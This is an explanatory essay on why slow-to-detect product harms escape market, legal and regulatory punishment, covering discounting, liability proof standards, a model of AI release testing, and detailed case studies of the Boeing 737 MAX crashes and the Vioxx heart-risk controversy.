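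All of these studies measure the loss once the news is out, but a firm deciding whether to take a shortcut would discount that loss because it lies in the future. Suppose a company worth $10 billion expects to lose 2.4% of its value, or $240 million, when customers discover the shortcut. At a 10% discount rate, that is equivalent to losing $146 million today if discovery is five years away and $54 million if it is fifteen. At a 50% rate, the loss from discovery in five years is equivalent to only $20 million today.

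Still, slow detection can't be the only reason markets punish firms lightly. News of a plane crash spreads within a day, yet the average airline in these studies lost very little. Boeing and Merck later lost far more.

### Proving harm in court

Damages could punish firms when the market doesn't. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares lawsuits with regulation on four points: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay in full for the harm they cause, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works well when firms understand their own risks better than officials could, but badly when firms can't pay or don't expect to be sued.

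The longer a harm takes to detect, the more likely the firm is to escape liability. Over ten or twenty years, pharmacies discard their records, witnesses die and the legal deadline for suing may pass. Courts could in theory compensate by raising damages. If only one victim in five wins a case, making the firm pay five times the harm in that case would restore its incentive to make products safe. But the court would need to know how many victims had not sued, and the firm would need to have the money.

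The company may not have the money if the harm has been growing all along. Suppose the sleeping pill's maker has $50 million in assets and owes $100,000 for each broken hip. If sales grow as in the earlier example, it could pay the $20 million it owes for the 200 injuries in the first six months. After two years and 3,000 injuries, it would owe $300 million, six times its assets. Once the bill passes $50 million, further injuries cost the company nothing, so damages give it no reason to prevent them.

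Even a rich company can escape if nobody can prove that its product caused a particular injury. In an ordinary civil case in the United States, the injured person has to show that the product "more likely than not" caused her injury, which means a probability above 50%. For a common injury like a broken hip, the best evidence is often a study comparing users with non-users. Lawyers and epidemiologists then use the attributable fraction, the share of injuries among users that would not have happened without the product. If RR is the relative risk:

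attributable fraction = (RR − 1)/RR

For the sleeping pill, with a relative risk of 1.4, this fraction is 0.4/1.4, or 29%. A woman who broke her hip while taking it can show only a 29% chance that the pill caused the fracture, so on this evidence she loses. If the relative risk were 2.3, the fraction would be 1.3/2.3, or 57%, and she would win. The dividing line is a relative risk of 2, where half the injuries among users are due to the product.

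This produces odd results when many people are injured. In a million person-years of use, users of the pill have 7,000 broken hips, of which the pill causes 2,000. If courts rely on the relative risk alone, none of the injured users can win, and the company pays nothing. If the relative risk were 2.3, there would be 11,500 broken hips, 6,500 of them due to the pill. All 11,500 people could win, including the 5,000 who would have broken a hip anyway.

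Courts can also look at the individual. A woman's case is stronger than the average implies if she had strong bones and fell an hour after her first dose, and weaker if she had already broken two hips. The attributable fraction can also be too low. If the pill makes people break a hip at 75 instead of at 80, it has harmed them, but a study that follows them into their eighties may not count their fractures as extra cases.

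The relative risk is uncertain, especially in a product's early years. If a study estimates it at 2.3 but the plausible range is 1.5 to 3.5, the attributable fraction could be anywhere from 33% to 71%. People who sue early may have evidence too imprecise to win, but if they wait for a better study, they may miss the filing deadline.

Victims may also be unable to prove which company made the product. Many companies sold DES, and by the time daughters of women who had taken it developed cancer, few could prove whose version their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court responded with a rule called market-share liability. A woman could sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its own share, unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took.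 A company with 30% of sales would pay 30% of the damages in every case, which over many cases should roughly equal the harm done by its own pills.

Market-share liability would help if several manufacturers had used the same dangerous coating on their heaters. It doesn't help someone who can't show that the product caused her injury. The characteristic DES cancer was extremely rare in young women who had not been exposed to the drug, so its cause was seldom in doubt. With the sleeping pill, a court would have to extend proportional payment from doubt about which company was responsible to doubt about the cause, which courts have seldom done, and award each of the 7,000 people 29% of her losses. The company would then pay for 2,000 broken hips, the number it had caused. But the 2,000 people it had injured would get less than a third of their losses, and most of the money would go to people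 it had not injured.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* concludes that society should leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts but regulate major health and environmental hazards directly. However, regulators also know less than they need to. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell therefore finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

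### Regulators after approval

A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue, but it has limited staff and needs political support. A disaster can help it get more of both. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he calls focusing events. These are sudden and fairly rare, do obvious harm or reveal that worse could follow, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time.

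A plane crash fits this description well, but the broken hips hardly fit it at all. People break hips every day across the country, and specialists learn about the extra cases long before the public does. A rise in the rate from 5 to 7 per 1,000 doesn't prompt a press conference. Birkland's work on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents also suggests that even a sudden disaster leads to less change when no organised group is ready to press for reform. People who don't know that their injuries have a common cause are unlikely to organise. A trial or a leaked document can sometimes draw attention to a slow harm, but usually only if somebody has already found good evidence.

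Approval also changes who has to prove what. Before a new drug goes on sale in the United States, the company has to show that it is safe and effective. If the FDA later wants to withdraw its approval and the company objects, the agency normally has to set out its grounds and offer a hearing. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a study finds 70 broken hips in 10,000 person-years with the sleeping pill and 50 in 10,000 person-years without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 4 extra broken hips per 1,000 person-years. A regulator could refuse to approve the pill on this evidence because the company had not ruled out a serious danger, but if the pill were already approved, the company could use the same study to argue that nobody had proved any danger.

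US pesticide law in the 1980s shows how long a response can take under such rules. According to another article in *Regulation*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nearly always took a pesticide off the market by cancelling its registration. The agency first reviewed the risks and benefits and invited comments, and manufacturers could then demand a hearing before a judge. The process took several years, and companies could keep making and selling the pesticide until it ended. Even after a cancellation, people could generally use up what was left.

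The EPA could stop sales faster by declaring an emergency, but it then had to compensate everyone who held stocks of the pesticide and, if asked, dispose of them. It had done this for only three pesticides in 15 years, and the bill for those three could have exceeded $100 million. The agency wanted Congress to abolish the payments. The article defended them, arguing that without the expense the EPA would give in to political pressure and ban pesticides too hastily. The article cited the 1983 emergency ban on ethylene dibromide, a fumigant, as an example of such an overreaction. Officials sometimes respond to false alarms, and making the agency pay for emergency action should discourage that. But it also discourages action on real dangers, and those supported by only moderate evidence are the most likely to be neglected.

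### Reasons not to look

T is fixed in the reputation formula, but a firm can often influence how long discovery takes. If it doesn't follow up its customers or analyse their complaints, outsiders may need years to assemble the same evidence. Suppose a study by the firm would expose a shortcut after two years, but customers would take five years to discover it without the study. At a discount rate of 10%, skipping the study raises the premium needed to keep the firm honest from 22% to 65% of what the shortcut saves. The firm also saves the cost of the study.

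A study can also create legal trouble. If it finds a danger, the firm may have to warn customers, and anyone who sues can use the results to show that the firm knew. The firm may gain very little from a study that finds no danger, because most customers already assumed the product was safe.

In a 1992 article on liability and information, Shavell showed that a firm's incentive to investigate its product's dangers depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product does whether or not it was careless or knew of the danger, so it has good reason to find out about dangers that it could cheaply prevent. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took too little care. It can then protect itself by not investigating if the court judges it only on what it actually knew, but not if the court considers what a reasonable firm would have discovered.

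In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field and must test its products. This should make deliberate ignorance less attractive, but it is still difficult to show, perhaps twenty years later, what a test that nobody ran would have found. Even strict liability gives a firm little reason to investigate if it expects that victims will never trace their injuries to its product.

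Some firms investigate anyway. A fault is usually cheaper to fix before a million people own the product, and a firm that finds it early can correct it before anyone sues. These benefits are largest when the people at risk are customers who will pay less for a product they believe is dangerous, and much smaller when the harm falls on other people.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models this difference. In the model, a developer can release a new AI system to everyone at once, or try it on a small group and decide later. Customers will pay less for a system they expect to harm them, so the developer takes that harm into account. It also suffers its own share of any harm to society, but ignores everyone else's.

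Suppose society consists of 1,000 people, including the developer, and the system is worth $100 to each user after subtracting any harm to that user. Each user also imposes an expected cost of 50 cents on every one of the 1,000 people, perhaps because the system spreads false information. The total cost of $500 per user exceeds the $100 benefit, so society would want a test before any general release. The developer can charge $100 per user and bears only 50 cents of the cost, so it releases the system immediately. In general, the developer and society agree when the uncertainty about harm to others is very low or very high. Between those extremes, the developer releases systems that society would prefer to test first, and keeps selling some that society would withdraw after seeing the results.

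Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes would solve the problem only if it could pay. Suppose the $500 is an average of a 10% chance of about $5,000 in harm per user and a 90% chance of none. If the developer can't lose more than the $100 it earned from each user, it expects to pay only $10 per user and will still release the system without a test. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider charging developers in advance for the harm that a regulator expects. This avoids the limit on what developers can lose, but works badly when developers and regulators disagree about the danger. To set the right charge, the regulator would have to know what the developer privately believes, which the developer would have a reason to misreport.

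They instead recommend that the regulator decide when a system needs testing and whether the developer may release it afterwards. In their model, testing doesn't necessarily hold back innovation. Society may even want a more ambitious system than the developer would have built, because it can try the system on a few people and withdraw it if the results are bad. However, developers may still choose to build riskier systems than society would like, since the regulator steps in only once a system exists.

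The main version of the model also assumes that a test on a tiny group is as informative as a release to the whole population. This is reasonable for a fault that shows up whenever someone uses the product, but much less so for a diffuse harm like the broken hips from the sleeping pill, which a small trial would probably miss.

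## The Boeing 737 MAX: two crashes and a grounding

After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, regulators let the model keep flying until a second one crashed four months later. The first crash was impossible to miss, but detecting the harm quickly did not lead regulators to correct it quickly.

### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering replacing its 737 with a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer to develop than an updated 737. The following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and called the result the 737 MAX.

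Airlines save money if their pilots can move from an older 737 to a new one without simulator training. Boeing promised that they could, and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX if its pilots did need the training. The promise gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new that pilots might have to learn.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already pointing steeply upwards. To compensate, Boeing added new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose of a level aircraft towards the ground, and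 do it again after the pilots had pulled up.

### What Boeing left out

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what Boeing knew. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and they judge both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, harshly. But much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own files.

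In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot tried to recover from an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. FAA guidance suggests that pilots should react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The test pilot took more than ten, and described the outcome as "catastrophic". Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of having told the FAA.

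In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours after approving the change, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff who took part in flight tests had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. Boeing also delivered most MAX aircraft with a faulty cockpit alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the congressmen who led the House investigation, write that Boeing revealed the fault only after the first crash.

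Boeing took safety shortcuts when it left MCAS out of the manual and failed to follow up on the simulator result. It is uncertain whether Boeing would have taken more care without competition from Airbus. Boeing's promise that airlines could avoid simulator sessions is the clearest link between the competition and the shortcuts, because a frank description of MCAS might have led the FAA to require those sessions.

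### From the first crash to the grounding

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told them to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely.

A full report of this near miss could have prevented the crash, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log listed the warnings he had seen and left out the step that had saved the aircraft. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

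| Date | Event | Days after first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash | 0 |
| 7 November 2018 | FAA emergency directive to airlines | 9 |
| 3 December 2018 | FAA risk analysis | 35 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines crash | 132 |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the MAX | 133 |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the MAX | 135 |
| 18 November 2020 | FAA lets the MAX fly again | 751 |

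The danger was clear by the time of the event in the table's second row. Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA in August 2019, later told Congress in writing that after the Lion Air crash the agency knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. By the time it issued the directive, the agency had decided that Boeing would have to change the design. Boeing's Safety Review Board initially put the problem in a lesser category on 6 November. According to slides published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), the board then reclassified it as a threat to the aircraft because the chance of losing an aircraft exceeded one in a billion per flight.

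Time to signal was therefore about 17 months, counting from the MAX's first airline flight in May 2017. Response lag depends on whether the directive counts as a change to the product. If it does, the FAA responded almost immediately; otherwise the lag was about four months. The directive told airlines to remind pilots how to stop a stabiliser that moved by itself. As FlightGlobal points out, it did not mention MCAS, and it changed nothing in the aircraft.

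Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft during those months, bringing the fleet to 387. On 1 March 2019 the company's shares closed at a record high. Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had failed and MCAS had pushed the nose down four times.

### Fifteen more crashes

The FAA's December analysis estimated how many crashes and deaths would occur if Boeing never fixed MCAS. The analysts assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that, with the directive's instructions, 99 crews in 100 would recover when MCAS misfired. They projected 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet. That is about one crash every two years if the fleet lasts 30 years, the figure the House committee gives, or one every three years if it lasts 45, as some press reports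 say.

That is a terrible record for a modern airliner. In the decade before the grounding, only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline, in more than 90 million flights, according to the FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites a *Wall Street Journal* calculation that 15 crashes roughly equaled the total number of fatal passenger accidents, from any cause, involving Boeing's 757, 767, 777, 787 and newest 747s over three decades.

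The FAA let the MAX fly because it expected nearly all of those crashes to come much later, when thousands of aircraft would be in service. It expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019. Grams Luftfartsblogg's *MAX Oppdatering* (2019), which reprints press coverage of the analysis, explains that the agency assumed that about 300 aircraft would fly for 200 days before the fix. The agency would have grounded them if the risk over that period had reached 2%.

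A rough calculation shows how the same analysis could produce both 15 crashes and a risk below 2%. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 to 45 years, 15.4 crashes is one for every 9,400 to 14,000 years of aircraft service. Three hundred aircraft flying for 200 days add up to 164 years of service, so the chance of another crash in that time is between 1.2% and 1.7%.

The risk estimate depended on the assumption about pilots, because the risk rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail to recover. If 2 crews in 100 failed instead of 1, the chance of another crash before the fix would have been between 2.3% and 3.5%, and by its own standard the FAA should have grounded the MAX.

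There was little evidence for the 1% figure. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, describes another analysis of this kind that he did in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. He asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly to a particular failure, got wildly different answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable figure. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

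By December 2018, two airline crews had faced a misfiring MCAS. One crashed, and the other survived with the help of a third pilot. If only 1 crew in 100 fails, as the FAA estimated, the chance of at least one crash in two attempts is about 2%. But that estimate was for pilots who had received the directive, and neither crew had heard of MCAS. The Ethiopian crew was a fairer test, because the airline said its pilots had trained on the new procedure. The crew began the procedure correctly but did not complete it and could not recover.

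Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also challenged the forecast, using the MAX's crash record. The fleet had averaged about 200 aircraft over two years and had two crashes, or one a year. At that rate, 4,800 aircraft would have 24 crashes a year, compared with the FAA's forecast of one every two or three years. Barnett's figure includes the Ethiopian crash, which the FAA could not have known about in December, and assumes that nothing would improve. But the Lion Air crash alone should have raised doubts, because the MAX had flown fewer than 340 aircraft-years at that point, and the FAA expected at least 9,400 between crashes once pilots had the directive.

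### Blaming the pilots

Boeing and the FAA thought that better-prepared pilots would have saved the Lion Air flight. This was easy to believe because the airline had a history of accidents and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. Yet the captain had flown older 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200. On 14 February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, and his colleagues described the crash to congressional leaders as a "one-off". Bahrami later said he had not known the details of the analysis projecting 15 more crashes.

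They also thought the fix would be quick. In late November a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that it might take about six weeks. At the end of January Boeing was still telling the FAA that MCAS made no difference to flight safety, and it proposed that pilots learn about the revised version by reading about it. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that reading might not be enough.

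The FAA did not begin asking Boeing detailed questions about how MCAS worked until January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. FAA staff wrote a report on their findings, which managers were still reviewing when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

The FAA said that it had followed its standard procedure and had used the risk analysis to confirm that the directive was the right response. Bahrami argued, correctly, that pilots are part of the system and that every aircraft relies on them to deal with some failures. A regulator that grounded every model after one crash would also often do so unnecessarily. The US Transportation Department's inspector general agreed that the FAA had followed its usual process, HSToday reports. But the inspector general also found that the agency had not updated the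 guidance for more than a decade and had no good data on how pilots react in emergencies. The procedure therefore relied on a guess about pilots' reactions, and following it did not protect passengers.

The FAA was slow again after the second crash, though this time the delay was days instead of months. Some of its engineers recommended grounding the MAX at once, and one drafted an analysis estimating the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, according to Airlinerwatch (2023). He did not finish it because he lacked detailed flight data. Senior officials also wanted that data, and by the time they acted, 51 other regulators had grounded the aircraft.

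### Why crashes are easy to trace

Satellite data on the Ethiopian flight's path and evidence from the wreckage settled the matter. Searchers found the jackscrew, which moves the stabiliser, in the full nose-down position. Both the flight path and the jackscrew's position resembled the evidence from the Lion Air crash. Searchers recovered the Ethiopian plane's flight recorders the day after it crashed, and data from the recorders confirmed the similarity within a week.

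Aviation investigates its failures more thoroughly than any other consumer industry. Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, both built to survive a crash. An international agreement sets out who must investigate and gives a right to take part to the countries where the aircraft was made, where the airline is based and where the crash happened. Investigators can also read each aircraft's maintenance records. In the Lion Air case, they used them to trace the sensor to the Florida workshop that had rebuilt it.

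Air investigators needed only one crash to detect the problem, because the recorder showed MCAS moving the stabiliser. Statistics therefore matter much less here than they do for broken hips caused by the sleeping pill. The sequential test for vaccines, which needs at least three cases, would not have raised an alarm after either MAX crash.

Unsafe aircraft are also easier to withdraw because there are few of them and few operators. Regulators knew where all 387 MAXs were, and 59 airlines flew them all. Once authorities had decided to act, they took the entire fleet out of service in eight days, whereas a carmaker that recalls a million vehicles can spend years trying to reach their owners.

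### What the grounding cost

The FAA lifted its grounding order 619 days after the Ethiopian crash. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion in compensation, fines and legal fees. Estimates of its indirect losses, mainly from about 1,200 cancelled orders, exceed $60 billion, though the pandemic would have led some airlines to cancel anyway. Without adjusting for inflation, the direct costs alone were roughly a thousand times the average loss in market value that Chalk found for manufacturers at fault in earlier crashes.

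The second crash hurt Boeing financially more than the first, mostly because regulators grounded the plane. Boeing had to compensate airlines for aircraft they could not fly and store hundreds more that it could not deliver. After the first crash, of a Lion Air flight, there was no grounding, and Boeing's share price recovered within months. So the market punished Boeing severely only after regulators had intervened.

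The $20 billion comes to about $4 million for each aircraft in the expected fleet of 4,800, four times what Boeing would have owed Southwest per aircraft for simulator training. A company that foresaw this penalty would have paid for the training. But the prospect of a penalty can't deter a firm that doesn't believe it is taking the risk, and Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would cope.

The correction to the aircraft itself was thorough. MCAS now compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and pilots had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again. The FAA checked the design changes itself instead of delegating this to Boeing. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that strengthened FAA oversight of new designs. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Keeps Commitment to Safety with 737 MAX Oversight Hearing*, the law also requires manufacturers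 to disclose technological changes and protects whistleblowers.

The FAA was slower to reform its own risk analysis. Congress ordered the National Academies of Sciences to review the method, but the FAA refused to discuss the MAX analysis with the reviewers. They also found that the agency had only one recognised expert in the technique. In 2023, four years after the second crash, the inspector general was still asking the FAA to write down how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

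### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded all 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug, and most were flying again within a few weeks.

This grounding was an easier decision than the earlier one, though the FAA may also have learned to act faster. The aircraft had a hole in its side that no pilot could have caused. Mechanics could inspect a door plug in hours, whereas rewriting MCAS took Boeing two years. A brief grounding of 171 aircraft also costs far less than an indefinite grounding of several hundred.

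The aircraft left Boeing's factory five years after the Lion Air crash without the four bolts that should have held the door plug in place. After inspecting the grounded aircraft, the FAA called the problems in Boeing's quality system "unacceptable", according to the US Department of Transportation, and stopped the company from increasing MAX production.

These faults survived such an expensive correction partly because the crash investigations pointed to MCAS, a design mistake. Every MAX had the same software, so two crashes revealed a fault in all of them, whereas a missing bolt affects one aircraft. The Alaska jet flew for about two months before its plug came off, and others with loose bolts might have flown for longer. Poor factory work is therefore slower to detect than a bad design, even in an industry that investigates every crash.

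Ed Pierson, a former manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, had repeatedly warned Boeing about conditions there. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* reports that he urged Congress to look into them in December 2019. The House committee devoted a chapter of its report to production pressure. In January 2023 Senator Maria Cantwell asked the FAA for a special audit of Boeing's production system, covering 11 subjects, including its control over suppliers, according to a letter from the FAA (2023). But no accident had yet forced anyone to act on these warnings, and the 2020 law had dealt mainly with how the FAA approves new designs.

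Another MAX hazard shows how long a repair can take when no crash has occurred. After two incidents in 2023, investigators found that a feature of the MAX's engines could let smoke into the aircraft. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes a later inspector general's report that said pilots remained vulnerable. The inspector general asked the FAA to monitor how long a permanent fix took to install, since Boeing was still adding aircraft that would need one.

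### Boeing in 2026

Boeing has avoided a criminal trial. In 2021 it reached a settlement with the Justice Department that postponed prosecution. After the door plug failure, prosecutors decided that Boeing might have broken the terms. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December 2024. Wicho (2025) reports in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that the judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, while making clear that he disagreed.

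Families of the victims have had more success in the civil courts. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so juries have only had to decide how much it should pay. One awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a separate fund of $444.5 million for the estates of all 346 victims was due to begin payments in September 2026. That is an average of about $1.3 million per victim.

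Investors who accuse Boeing of hiding safety problems have found it harder to recover their losses. An appeals court reversed a decision that had let them sue as a group (Law360, *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*). In more than a dozen lawsuits over the door plug, the parties are still gathering evidence (Law360, *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*).

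Airlines have kept buying the 737 MAX. *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026) puts the backlog at 4,870 unfilled orders. Airbus, the main alternative, also has a long queue, so an airline that gave up on Boeing would probably wait years for a replacement. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the FAA let Boeing raise production to 47 aircraft a month. At that rate the backlog would take more than eight years to clear.

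Boeing (2026) announced that the FAA has also certified the 737-10, the largest MAX, which has an improved system for measuring the angle of attack. Faulty readings of that angle had misled MCAS. Boeing is opening another 737 production line to meet demand. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the FAA must audit the line before Boeing can deliver aircraft from it.

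## Vioxx: five years to withdraw a drug that raised heart attack risk

The painkiller Vioxx probably injured far more Americans than the 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes, but the harm was spread across individual heart attacks. Merck sold the drug for more than five years, and for over three of those years the company's own trials already contained good evidence of the danger.

### A painkiller that was gentler on the stomach

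People with arthritis often take painkillers such as ibuprofen or naproxen for years. These drugs can make the stomach bleed, sometimes fatally (Berman, 2021). They block an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX, which has two main forms. COX-2 helps produce pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocked COX-2 and largely spared COX-1. It relieved pain about as well as the older drugs and caused fewer ulcers.

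A rival got there first. Celebrex, another COX-2 drug, went on sale in the United States in January 1999. The FDA approved Vioxx on 21 May, according to Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, and Merck launched it within days. Merck then caught up quickly, with the help of more than $100 million a year in advertising to the public. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, give the number of US prescriptions:

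| Year | Vioxx (millions) | Celebrex (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 4.8 | 17.5 |
| 2000 | 20.6 | 24.9 |
| 2001 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| 2002 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| 2003 | 19.8 | 23.7 |
| 2004 | 13.9 | 23.9 |

It is less clear that Merck took a safety shortcut than that Boeing did. The FDA based its approval on trials that lasted three to six months and involved low-risk patients, according to *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*. Yet in a later analysis of Merck's trials, quoted by MDedge, the doctor Joseph Ross and his colleagues said that concerns about the heart had come up during the drug's development in the late 1990s. There was also a plausible way for Vioxx to cause heart attacks. It blocks COX-2, which reduces a substance that widens blood vessels and prevents clots, but it spares COX-1, so the body keeps making another substance that promotes clots. Merck could have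 run a long trial to count heart attacks before the launch, but Celebrex would have got further ahead in the meantime. That gave Merck a motive to skip the trial, though it doesn't prove that competition was the reason.

### Heart attacks that looked ordinary

At the time, almost a million Americans a year went to hospital with a heart attack, and 200,000 to 300,000 died. People with arthritis are often old, and rheumatoid arthritis itself makes heart disease more likely. More than 40% of middle-aged and elderly Vioxx users on Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which covers people with low incomes, already had cardiovascular disease. When a patient like that had a heart attack, the doctor had no reason to suspect a painkiller.

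On the day Merck withdrew the drug, reporters asked the FDA why its reporting system had not caught the problem. Steven Galson, the acting head of its drug centre, said that separating heart disease caused by a drug from the millions of other cases "is almost impossible", according to Pink Sheet (2004).

The World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions supports him. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched it for acute heart attacks in people taking Vioxx. The first report arrived in late 2003, more than four years after the launch. The reports did not reach the usual threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, when Vioxx was already off the market. The database eventually held 2,422 reports, 93% of them about heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal.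 Doctors and patients made the connection after seeing it in the news, and Patadia and colleagues suspect that lawyers encouraged some of the reports.

### The naproxen argument

The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck ran to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. It randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to a high dose of Vioxx, 50 mg a day, for a median of nine months. Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000. As expected, the Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems, but it had 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group. If the drugs were equally risky, chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in 650 trials.

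VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does, and nobody in the trial was supposed to be taking aspirin. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) reports that regulators in Australia and elsewhere accepted Merck's explanation.

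For naproxen to explain the whole difference, it would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and found that its users had 14% fewer heart attacks, with a plausible range of 1% to 25%. If naproxen had that effect in VIGOR, Vioxx still multiplied the risk by 4.3 instead of 5. But all but one of those studies appeared in 2002 or later, so Merck's explanation was more reasonable in 2000 than it was afterwards.

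The published article left out three of the 20 heart attacks, so its readers saw a smaller difference than the FDA did. In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* issued an "expression of concern" saying that some of the authors had known about the three well before publication. The authors replied that the three had occurred after the cut-off date for counting heart problems. But that date was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, so the article counted the drug's benefit for longer than its harm.

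### Four years of dispute

In August 2001, three cardiologists published a warning about Vioxx (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol 2001). They reported that Vioxx patients in the VIGOR trial had heart attacks at a rate of 0.74% a year, compared with 0.52% for people who took a placebo in other trials. This was weak evidence, because the VIGOR patients had been chosen for having rheumatoid arthritis and the placebo patients had not. The same method made Celebrex look slightly worse than Vioxx. They asked for further trials.

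The drug's label did not mention the heart risk until April 2002, nearly two years after the FDA received the VIGOR results. The change had a modest effect on sales. Vioxx prescriptions fell by 22% between 2001 and 2003, but Celebrex prescriptions also fell, by 13%, without the same warning.

Meanwhile, researchers were comparing Vioxx users with other people in insurance and medical records. They fairly consistently found a higher risk at the high dose, but results at the standard dose of 25 mg or less were mixed. In one review, only three of nine analyses of the standard dose found a statistically significant increase, and all three were barely significant. The study that drew the most attention, by FDA drug safety official David Graham and his colleagues, used the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan. Vioxx users had 59% more serious heart disease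 than Celebrex users, and those on high doses had 3.6 times as much. Naproxen users had slightly more heart disease than people who had stopped taking this kind of painkiller, which was further evidence against Merck's explanation of VIGOR.

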